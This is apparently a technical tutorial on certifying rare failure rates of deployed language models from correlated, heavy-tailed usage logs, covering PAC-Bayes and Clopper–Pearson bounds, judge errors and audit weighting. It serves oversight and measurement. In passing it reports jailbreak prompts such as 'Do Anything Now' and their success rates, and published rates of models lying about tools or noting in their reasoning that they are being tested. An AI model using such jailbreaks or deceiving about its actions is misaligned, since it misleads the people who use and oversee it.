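# Certifying rare-failure rates of deployed AI from correlated, heavy-tailed logs with PAC-Bayes bounds

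## What a failure-rate certificate claims

A failure-rate certificate is an upper bound on how often a deployed AI system fails, together with a stated chance that the bound is wrong. The operator computes it from records of real use. One example is "With 95% confidence, this model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 conversations." The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well performance on data already seen predicts performance on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of certificates from that theory dating from the late 1990s, remain valid when the operator uses the same data to choose a system and to certify it.

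Such statements are in demand because companies run language models at a large scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure too rare to show up in testing can therefore happen often in use.

Usage logs are far larger than test sets, and companies already count failures in them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks of March 2026. They found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses and fabricated facts in 322.3. They also tested a claim very close to a certificate, that every unknown type of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 2.86 of every 100,000 responses. A type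 that common would turn up about 20 times in 700,000 samples, and the chance of seeing it fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten unknown types brings the total chance of error to 5%. The claim also requires independent samples and an audit that catches every type occurring at least 10 times. Random sampling from a fixed two-week window makes independence reasonable for a claim about those two weeks, but a claim about the system at any other time needs further justification.

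### The terms and an example log

The log is the record of interactions from which the operator computes the certificate, an interaction being one request and the model's response. Each interaction gets a loss, a non-negative number. For a plain failure count the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but it can also be a size, such as a cost. The average loss over the $n$ logged interactions is the empirical rate,

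$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i ,$$

and anyone who holds the log can work it out. The true rate $R$ is the expected loss, which nobody can observe. The two differ partly because language models produce their outputs at random. The same query can go wrong on one attempt and pass on the next, and Jones and colleagues call its chance of going wrong the query's elicitation probability. An interaction that went well may still have carried a real chance of failure.

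A certificate is then a number $B$, computed from the log, for which the probability that $R$ exceeds $B$ is at most $\delta$. We call $\delta$ the error probability, so "95% confidence" means $\delta = 0.05$. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a typical certificate as an error rate of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. This probability refers to the procedure that produces the bounds, since any single bound is either right or wrong. If the operator collected many logs under the same conditions and computed a bound from each, at most a share $\delta$ of the bounds would fall below the true rate.

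The easiest case is a log with no failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one event in 100,000 samples, since $0.99997^{100{,}000}$ is about 0.05. So an operator who finds no failures in 100,000 independent interactions can certify a rate below 0.003% at $\delta = 0.05$.

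The example log is a hypothetical company's record of 1,000,000 interactions with 100,000 users, an average of ten each. Ten interactions failed, affecting 7 users. The company checked every interaction, labelled all of them correctly and wants $\delta = 0.05$. The empirical failure rate is 10 per million interactions, or 0.001%. The share of users who met at least one failure is 7 in 100,000, or 0.007%.

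The usual formulas assume that interactions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution. The example log almost certainly breaks that assumption. Suppose every user had ten interactions and the failures landed at random. Ten failures form 45 pairs, and in each pair the second failure has 9 chances in 999,999 of coming from the same user as the first. The chance that at least one pair shares a user is then about 45 × 9/999,999, or 0.04%, yet several failures in the log share a user. Some users are much more active than others, which raises the chance, but only an extreme imbalance would make this pattern likely.

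### Three true rates

When interactions depend on one another, "the true rate" is no longer a single number. In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) ask which expected value the observed average should approach. An operator has at least three candidates for that value.

The long-run rate is the failure rate the system would show over an unlimited period under unchanged conditions. The period-average rate is the average, over the log, of each interaction's probability of failure given everything before it. The rate next month is the expected failure rate over the coming weeks, given everything up to today. In *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes*, Zimin and Lampert (2015) study the long-run rate, which they call marginal risk, and a one-step version of the rate next month, which they call conditional risk. They note that the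 two risks are equal for i.i.d. data but can differ drastically for dependent data.

Suppose the example log covers ten weeks of 100,000 interactions each. The failure rate is 5 per million interactions in calm weeks and 30 per million in attack weeks, when people are trying to break the system's safeguards. Each week has an 80% chance of being the same kind as the week before, and the operator knows which kind it is when the week begins. The log happens to contain eight calm weeks followed by two attack weeks.

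| Target | Calculation | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| Period-average rate | (8 × 5 + 2 × 30) / 10 | 10 |
| Long-run rate | (5 + 30) / 2, since half of all weeks are attack weeks in the long run | 17.5 |
| Rate next month | 0.663 × 30 + 0.337 × 5 | 21.6 |

The weight in the last row is 0.663 because the log ended during an attack. The next four weeks have probabilities of 80%, 68%, 60.8% and 56.5% of being attack weeks, which average 66.3%. If the same ten weeks had run in the opposite order, so that the log ended in a calm week, the rate next month would be 13.4 per million and the other two rates would be unchanged.

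For ten failures in a million interactions, the standard i.i.d. formula gives a bound of about 17 per million. Here that bound is correct for the period-average rate but wrong for the other two rates, even though the failures were counted correctly.

Researchers disagree about which target to certify. Zimin and Lampert favour the conditional one for sequential prediction because a self-driving car, for example, does better with a classifier suited to its current driving conditions than with one that works well on average. Shalizi and Kontorovich object that the conditional target takes a different value after every history, and that pursuing it properly means learning how the future depends on the past, which is much harder than estimating an average. They prefer the long-run average, provided it is taken along the same history that produced the data. For example, suppose a single coin toss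 decides whether a system always fails or never fails. The failure rate averaged over the coin is one half, but the log of either system will show a rate of one or zero, however long it runs. In a certificate, the long-run rate must therefore mean the rate of this deployment rather than an average over deployments the company might have had.

An operator deciding whether to keep a system running mostly cares about next month's failure rate, which is the hardest of the three to certify. The calculation above needed the 80% figure and the assumption that no third kind of week would arrive. Real traffic isn't guaranteed to satisfy that assumption. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits among the things that change traffic. The period-average rate needs the fewest assumptions because it concerns weeks that are already over. It is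 still worth certifying when the failure count is known, because the count depends partly on luck. With independent interactions, a system whose period-average rate is 10 per million will show five failures or fewer in a million interactions about 7% of the time, and a customer or regulator judging the system would want to know the rate of 10 per million.

### Where heavy tails come in

Dependence and heavy tails in logs both break the usual formulas, but a plain failure rate does not have heavy tails. Each loss is 0 or 1, so its variance is $R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the true failure rate, and cannot exceed 1/4. One interaction in a log of a million can move the empirical rate by at most one in a million.

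A loss $\ell$ is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to make its exponential moments, and sometimes its variance, infinite. An exponential moment is the expected value of $e^{\lambda\ell}$ for some positive $\lambda$, and the usual proofs require it to be finite. Alquier's typical case is a loss that exceeds $t$ with a probability that shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$. Its variance is infinite if $\alpha$ is 2 or less. An operator can get such losses from a log of yes-or-no failures in several ways.

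The most obvious change is to weight failures by severity. Suppose nine of the ten failures in the example log cost 100 dollars each and the tenth cost a million. The average cost per interaction is 1.0009 dollars, but without the tenth failure it would be 0.0009. One interaction in a million accounts for 99.9% of the measured harm, and the log contains almost no information about how often such interactions occur.

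Summing failures by user has a similar effect. Because failures cluster on users, an analyst might treat each user as one observation whose loss is the number of failures that user met. One person running an automated script can meet thousands of failures, and the loss has no upper limit unless the operator sets one, for instance by limiting how many requests an account can make.

The last route is easy to overlook. Few companies can check every interaction, so suppose reviewers check everything an automatic filter flags and a random 1 in 1,000 of the rest. For the estimated failure rate to be right on average, the operator has to count each failure found among the rest as 1,000 failures. In a log of a million interactions, one such failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, which is a hundred times the empirical rate of the example log. The maximum weight is so far above the typical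 one that formulas for bounded losses give poor results. If some interactions have almost no chance of being checked, the weights have no useful maximum. Uneven sampling can still help reviewers find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, and Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards likely failures and correcting for the skew afterwards.

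### Choosing a system with the same log

So far the system has been fixed in advance, but an operator often wants to use the log to choose the best of several system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), alert thresholds, adapters (small sets of added weights that specialise a model) or monitors (second models that check the first). The operator can rerun a threshold or a monitor on the old log, but testing a prompt or an adapter requires fresh responses to the logged requests. Williams and colleagues tested models this way before release, keeping the opening of each real conversation and having the candidate model generate the next response.

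An ordinary certificate's guarantee does not hold for a candidate chosen because its bound was the lowest. Suppose 100 candidates have the same true failure rate, each has its own independent log and certificate, and each certificate is wrong with probability exactly 5%. The chance that at least one bound is too low is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Because the true rates are equal, the lowest bound is too low whenever any bound is, so an operator who deploys the candidate with the lowest bound has a wrong certificate with probability 99.4%. If the candidates share a log, their errors overlap and this probability is smaller, but there is no reason to expect it to fall back to 5%.

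PAC-Bayes bounds repair this. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes any guarantee that holds up to a small error with high probability. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over the candidates, the prior and the posterior. The operator fixes the prior before seeing the certifying data, while the posterior may depend on the data in any way. The posterior can spread over many candidates, in which case the system in use is a random draw from it, or it can sit entirely on one. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs, and a bad choice loosens the bound but leaves it valid. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior simultaneously, the average true rate under the posterior is at most the average empirical rate under it plus a penalty. *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data* (Alquier and Guedj, 2016) separates the penalty into a divergence,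 which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and a moment term, which measures how far observed averages typically stray from true ones.

The usual divergence is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. (Bounds for heavy-tailed data often use other members of a wider family, the f-divergences.) For a finite set of candidates, with prior $\pi$ and posterior $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{\theta} \rho(\theta)\,\log\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)} .$$

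Suppose a prior gives two models, A and B, a weight of one half each. A posterior that keeps the even split has a KL divergence of 0 from the prior. A posterior that puts 90% on A has a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37, and one that puts all its weight on A has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. In general, the divergence for choosing a single model is the logarithm of one over its prior weight. If the prior had given B only 1%, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6, for choosing B and about 0.01 for choosing A.

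The basic bound that Alquier proves adds the KL divergence to $\log(1/\delta)$, which is 3.0 at 95% confidence. Choosing between two equally weighted models therefore has the same effect on the bound as keeping one fixed model and lowering the error probability $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.025.

There are far more candidates when choosing among prompts. A uniform prior over all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) gives every prompt a penalty of 20 × log 50,000, or 216. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) replaces the uniform prior with a language model's own probabilities, which give a prompt that resembles natural text a much smaller penalty than a random string. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), uninformative priors over so many prompts can make the bound vacuous, especially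 when data are few, meaning that the bound exceeds 100% and rules out no error rate.

The moment term depends on how far the log's empirical failure rate typically strays from the true rate. If the example log were i.i.d. with a true rate of 10 per million, this error would typically be $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$, about 3.2 per million. Clustered failures and heavy-tailed losses make it larger. Alquier observes that the standard proofs use boundedness and independence only in the step that controls this error. A bound for real logs can therefore keep most of the standard argument if the error can be controlled another way.

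## What usage logs look like: correlated users, uneven harm and imperfect labels

The gap between an observed failure rate and the true one depends on the traffic that produced it. Two kinds of public record show such traffic. Serving traces list when each request arrived and often which account sent it, but usually omit the text. Chat datasets contain the conversations. Both differ considerably from traffic made up of a hundred thousand separate people with ten interactions each.

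### Heavy users and copied text

A few clients can send most of the requests. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to models on Alibaba's cloud platform. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests over two days. For a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, 10 of 25,913 clients sent half. A client can be one person or a whole application such as a chatbot, so a heavy client may represent thousands of people using the model through the same software and standing instructions.

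Chat datasets also have a long tail, in which a small fraction of addresses can produce a large share of the conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations, and collected 1,039,785 of them from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar dataset, holds a million conversations from 210,479 users. Both average about five conversations per address or user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, and removed addresses that looked like shared networks, meaning those linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. The filter removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, which had produced 677,000 conversations, or 21%.

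If the example log had the same shape, about 170 of its 100,000 users would account for 210,000 interactions, or about 1,240 each, and the remaining users would average eight. A few of those 170 users could determine the log's failure rate.

Much of the text is also copied. Hicke and Tomlinson traced large spikes in WildChat-4.8M to prompts with identical templates, sent in bulk for jobs such as translation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a filter for frequently repeated word sequences that cut the dataset's English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. An operator who counts all million conversations as separate evidence is mostly counting repeats. Thousands of copies of a harmless template lower the measured failure rate but provide almost no evidence about how the model handles other requests.

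### Bursts, repeated attempts and shared causes

Requests also bunch in time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) presents the longest public trace, which covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Most models on the platform received their traffic in bursts, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, and about 80% came within 10 seconds. A person can't type a request in 0.1 seconds, so much of this traffic is software calling the model in a loop.

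*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured bursts second by second in 1.48 billion requests from another marketplace. The busiest 5% of seconds carried between 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the hour. If requests arrived independently at 100 per second, the busiest 5% of seconds would carry only about 6%.

Separate accounts don't always belong to separate people, either. Nixon and colleagues found that many users of one popular model became active at the same moments. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications may be responsible, perhaps to get around limits on each account. The 7 affected users in the example log could be one person with seven accounts.

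Deliberate misuse combines several of these patterns. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of text circulating online. The most frequent appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times per user, and drew a response that an automatic filter flagged as toxic in 62% of cases. Another, "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times from 531 users and worked 16% of the time. Outcomes are correlated across users as well as within each user's repeated attempts, because a prompt that works on the current model will tend to work for everyone who pastes it in. The 211 users who sent the same prompt therefore provide something much closer to one test of the model than to 211 independent tests.

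Repetition matters even for prompts that rarely elicit a failure. Jones and colleagues observe that risk often concentrates in the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A query with an elicitation probability of only 1% has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of eliciting a failure at least once in 100 tries, and a persistent user can then try it again. A single long conversation may also contribute a run of failures, because ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows longer, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most*.

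A change to the model changes the failure rate for every user at once. In the WildChat conversations from April and May 2023, ChatGPT's messages were toxic more often than users' messages. The model's rate fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update on 27 June. If a log includes conversations from before and after such an update, its average failure rate describes neither version of the model.

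Traffic an hour after a burst may have little to do with it, but a person's habits last much longer. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals barely changed how they used it. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within a typical user's own history. Two requests from the same person can be alike even months apart, so a method that relies on correlation fading over time will do badly on a log like this unless it also tracks which user sent each request.

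### Published failure rates

Developers have begun to publish how often their models misbehave in real traffic, but they count different things. Williams and colleagues give the most detailed figures, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They count individual responses, which another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and report rates per conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts both users and messages. Its figures describe the user's state, such as possible signs of psychosis, so they measure how often a dangerous situation arises but not how well the model dealt with it.

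| Behaviour or sign | Unit | Rate per 100,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Response | 206.8 | Williams and colleagues |
| Hateful content | Response | 39.0 | Williams and colleagues |
| Help or praise for extremism | Response | 4.6 | Williams and colleagues |
| Stating in its reasoning that it is being tested | Response | 2.2 | Williams and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversation | Under 100 | Sharma and colleagues |
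| User shows possible signs of psychosis or mania | Message | 10 | OpenAI |
| User shows possible signs of psychosis or mania | User active that week | 70 | OpenAI |

The last two rows describe the same signs in the same traffic, but the rates differ by a factor of seven. They also show clustering. If the average active user sent 35 messages a week, the affected users would have sent an average of five such messages each. Had those messages been spread randomly across users, they would have come from about 0.35% of users instead of 0.07%. OpenAI's figures for suicide don't allow the same comparison, because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

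The example log's rate of 1 in 100,000 is lower than any of the 20 rates for GPT-5.4, but just within the range current methods can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, puts the limit of their approach at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that rare would appear three or four times in their sample of 700,000.

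Failure rates also change over time. Hateful content went from 11.4 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5 to 38.0 in GPT-5.1, 17.8 in GPT-5.2 and 39.0 in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, which complicates certifying a fixed system. They caution that changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Their figures also exclude business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so an operator who samples the same way can certify only the remaining traffic.

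### How unevenly harm is spread

There is little evidence on how severe failures are. Williams and colleagues sort failures by kind but give no common scale for comparing the severity of, for example, false claims about tools and sexual content involving minors. The latter occurred in 12.3 of every 100,000 responses. Sharma and colleagues grade severity by the potential for harm that a transcript suggests, since they rarely see what the user did next.

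OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents provides the nearest thing to a count by severity. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system, and no real session reached the highest level.

Even if a log contains no top-level events, their possible average cost can be large. Assuming that sessions are independent and the monitor misses nothing, 20 million sessions without a top-level event rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above 3 in 20 million, or 0.15 per million. If each event would cost a million dollars, a rate at that limit would cost an average of 15 cents per session. That is thirty times the cost of the 1,000 moderate alerts, which at 100 dollars each average half a cent per session.

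None of these publications reports a cost for each incident, so they cannot show whether the losses have finite variance. An operator who wants to certify average harm has to base the assumption of finite variance on something else, such as refunds, insurance claims or a contractual cap on damages.

### False alarms and missed failures

So far, every interaction in the example log has had a correct label. In practice, nobody reads a million interactions, and most are labeled by a judge, a model that labels other models' output. Suppose the company's judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good interactions. The log has 999,990 good interactions, so the judge raises about 1,000 false flags in addition to the 10 correct ones. The apparent failure rate is then about 1,010 per million, roughly a hundred times the true rate, and 99% of the flags are wrong. OpenAI compares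 the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't make the estimate reliable. Even if the company knew that the false-alarm rate was exactly 1 in 1,000, the number of false flags would vary by about 32 from log to log, which is three times the number of real failures. The company needs people to read the flagged cases, which would take a few days for all 1,010.

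Missed failures are harder to find because they sit among the 998,990 interactions that nobody flagged. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors over the user messages in WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of them and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked cases that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. If every flag were right and the two tools missed cases independently, the true share would be 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or 13.2%, whereas at least one tool flagged 10.5%. If the tools tended to miss the same difficult cases, even more would go undetected.

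To bound the rate of missed failures, the company can have people check a random sample of unflagged interactions. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 checks that find no failures, since $0.99999^{300{,}000}$ is about 0.05. At a minute per check, that is 5,000 hours of reading. If the company only wants to rule out ten or more missed failures in this log, it can sample without replacement and stop at about 259,000 checks. Either way, the missed-failure rate could still be almost as high as the 1 in 100,000 failure rate already found. The check also uses the entire 5% error probability. If the company reserves half of that for the certificate on the flagged failures, the number of checks rises to about 369,000.

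### Correcting the judge with human labels

There is a more economical way to combine many cheap labels with a few good ones. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. Let $f_i$ be the judge's label for interaction $i$ and $\ell_i$ the correct one. The company picks interactions for human review at random, choosing interaction $i$ with probability $q_i$, and sets $a_i = 1$ if a person reviews it and 0 if not. The corrected estimate is

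$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{q_i}\,(\ell_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the failure rate according to the judge. The second estimates the judge's average error from the reviewed cases and adds it back. Dividing by $q_i$ weights each reviewed case to represent similar unreviewed cases, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is.

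A corrected estimate that is right on average can still be too noisy to measure rare failures. Suppose people review a random 1 in 100 interactions from the example log, about 10,000 in all. They should find around 10 of the 1,000 false flags, but the number could easily be 7 or 13, and each one shifts the estimate by 100 per million. The typical error is about 315 per million, when the true rate is 10 per million. Using only the 10,000 human labels and ignoring the judge would give a typical error of about 31 per million. The corrected estimate's error is ten times larger because the judge makes 1,000 mistakes on a log with 10 failures.

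A judge does improve this estimate when its mistakes are rarer than the failures it is meant to detect, as they are for common failures. For a behaviour as frequent as fabricated facts, at about 3,223 per million, a judge that misses a tenth of cases and has the same false-alarm rate as before makes about 1,319 mistakes in a million interactions. The same 10,000 reviews then give a typical error of 361 per million with the judge and 565 without it.

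The company can estimate the rate of rare failures much more precisely by reviewing some cases with higher probability than others. If people check every flagged case, $q_i = 1$ for those cases, and the second term removes all 1,000 false flags with no sampling error. Only the judge's misses then have to be estimated from a sample.

### How partial audits create heavy tails

Suppose the company runs the audit described earlier, reviewing all the flags and 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged interactions, about 2,000 checks altogether. Each missed failure the audit finds has a weight of 1,000, so it adds 1,000 per million to the estimated rate. Suppose too that the judge caught ten failures and missed another ten, so the log contains 20. The audit has about a 1% chance of finding any of the missed ten, in which case the company reports at least 1,010 per million. Otherwise it reports 10 per million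 and has no sign that anything is wrong. The estimate averages exactly 20 per million over many audits, although no single audit can produce that figure.

These weights at least have a maximum of 1,000. Many companies would sooner let the judge decide where people look, with a higher chance of review for interactions that it scores as more suspicious. That is sensible, but it can leave the weights with no limit. Suppose the judge gives each interaction a score between 0 and 1, the company uses the score as the probability of review, and the scores of real failures are spread evenly over that range. A failure with score $q$ contributes $1/q$ to the sum if somebody reviews it and 0 otherwise. The chance that its contribution exceeds some number $t \geq 1$ is

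$$\int_0^{1/t} q \, dq = \frac{1}{2t^2},$$

and a tail that shrinks like $t^{-2}$ has infinite variance. Certifying a rate from such weights takes a bound made for heavy tails. The simplest precaution is a floor under the review probability: if every interaction has at least a 1% chance of review, no weight exceeds 100, at a price of about 10,000 extra checks on this log.

The correction rests on several assumptions besides the floor. The company must know each $q_i$ and choose cases for review at random, which fails if reviewers skip long or unpleasant conversations. It must also settle the judge's instructions before the review, because a judge tuned on the reviewed cases will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. The usual confidence interval around $\hat R$ treats interactions as independent. It also relies on a normal approximation that needs many reviewed mistakes, so it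 is unreliable when an audit finds one missed failure or none.

It also treats the human labels as correct. In OpenAI's work on mental health, expert clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed a user's task, and the two agreed on 62% of the sample. Those were difficult cases, and most failures that an operator cares about should be easier to recognise. But the audit weights multiply reviewers' mistakes too. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 good interactions as failures, an audit of 999 unflagged cases will turn up about one false failure, which adds 1,000 per million to a rate whose true value is 10 per million. Having a second reviewer check every failure found in the unflagged sample takes very little work, since there are so few, and removes most of this error.

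## The standard certificate: independent interactions and yes-or-no failures

Suppose for now that every interaction in the example log is independent of the others, every label is correct, each loss is 0 or 1, and the company finalized its system before the log began. Statisticians have had an exact answer for this case since 1934, and it is the baseline for the more general bounds.

### No failures: the rule of three

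If each interaction fails with probability $R$, then $n$ independent interactions all go well with probability $(1-R)^n$. After a log with no failures, the certificate $B$ is the rate at which that probability drops to $\delta$:

$$(1-B)^n = \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta) = \ln 20 \approx 2.996$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million interactions without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 3 per million. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses the exact form to calculate how many fresh inputs are needed to show that variants of a compressed model behave alike.

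Multiplying the probabilities requires the interactions to be independent, but they don't need to have the same failure probability. If the probabilities differ, the chance of a log without failures is at most $(1-\bar R)^n$, where $\bar R$ is their average, so the rule still holds for the average rate. Correlation, however, can make the bound too low. If each user's ten interactions always succeeded or failed together, a million interactions would amount to 100,000 independent trials, and the correct bound would be 30 per million rather than 3.

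### Any number of failures: the Clopper–Pearson bound

With $k$ failures in the log, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the rate $B$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}B^j(1-B)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures when the true rate is $B$. The certificate can be wrong only if the log shows so few failures that, at the true rate, the probability of seeing that number or fewer is below 5%. By definition, such logs occur less than 5% of the time.

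On the example log, this gives the 17 per million quoted earlier, which is 70% above the observed rate. Only more data or more assumptions will lower it much.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the method to the chance that a model answers one particular prompt harmfully. They also want a lower bound, so they allow each bound half of the error probability. Doing the same for the example log would raise its upper bound to 18.4 per million. Independence is easier to justify in their setting than in a usage log, because the software samples each response anew from the same prompt.

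The plots also show the bounds jumping whenever a harmful response appears. The formula assumes that the operator fixed the size of the log in advance, so an operator who recomputes the bound every day and publishes it when it is low loses the guarantee.

### Error bars in ordinary evaluations

Most people who evaluate language models use a simpler method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the standard error, which for yes-or-no scores is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, and a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. The central limit theorem justifies this interval because the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. A 95% upper bound alone uses 1.645 standard errors instead.

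On the example log, the standard error is the 3.2 per million computed earlier, so the upper bound is 15.2 per million. The difference from 17.0 matters because a system with a true rate of 15.2 per million would show ten failures or fewer 11% of the time, which is more than twice the error probability the bound should have. The discrepancy grows as failures get rarer.

| Failures in a million | Exact bound, per million | Normal bound, per million | Chance of this few failures if the true rate equals the normal bound |
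|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 11% |
| 100 | 118.1 | 116.4 | 7% |

The last column should be 5% throughout. The first row is the dangerous one because a system that fails once in a million interactions has a 37% chance of producing a log with no failures, and the normal formula would then certify that it never fails.

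Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same defects in small evaluations. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals shrank to zero width and others extended beyond 100%. They advise against the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. When failures are rare, the quality of the approximation depends on the number of failures, so a log of a million interactions can still be too small.

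Bowyer and colleagues don't recommend Clopper–Pearson either, because they consider its intervals too wide. Their objection is reasonable because failure counts are whole numbers, so the method can't match its stated error probability exactly. If the true rate is 10 per million, for example, its upper bound is wrong only 2.9% of the time. They prefer either the Wilson interval, which is another approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior on the rate.

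The choice of method hardly matters on the example log. The Wilson upper bound is 16.7 per million, and the Bayesian one agrees with Clopper–Pearson to several figures. But for a log with no failures, the Wilson bound is only 2.7 per million, and a system just above that rate produces such a log 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% a 95% bound allows. Being right 95% of the time on average over many possible rates is enough for comparing models, but a certificate needs that reliability at whatever rate the system really has.

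#### Clustered standard errors

Miller also proposes a correction for related questions, such as several about one passage of text. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of observations in the same group:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j\,\in\, c}(\ell_i-r)(\ell_j-r).$$

The extra terms roughly cancel when scores within a group are unrelated, while a group whose scores always agree counts as one observation. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 for DROP, a reading-comprehension test, by 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages, and by 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

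In the example log, each user's interactions also form a group. Ten failures on 7 users can split in several ways, from three users with two failures each to one user with four. Depending on the split, the clustered standard error is between 4.0 and 4.7 per million, which raises the upper bound to between 16.6 and 17.7 per million. This is an improvement, but the whole correction comes from the one to three users who had more than one failure. If those users had not used the system that month, the formula would have found no correlation. With no failures, it still gives a standard error of zero.

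Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how severe this can be on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school maths problems into templates and makes many variants of each by changing its details. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time and checked how often an ordinary interval with nominal 95% coverage contained the score for the full set. It did so 99% of the time when the problems came from 100 different templates, but 51% of the time when they came from 10, because the scores varied more than three times as much while the interval stayed the same width.

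Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered errors, raised the figure to 85%. On 40 tasks from a single code repository in a programming benchmark, the equivalent method's intervals never contained the true score, because differences between groups can't be estimated from one group. Qiu got much better results by estimating the correlation from separate pilot data, but the pilot would have to be very large for failures as rare as those in the example log.

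Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors make intervals too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the groups reached nominal coverage, although the simulated data came from that same model.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

Everything so far certifies one system fixed in advance. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound drops that restriction and keeps the other assumptions. It measures the gap between an observed rate $q$ and a true rate $p$ by the KL divergence between two biased coins, written with small letters:

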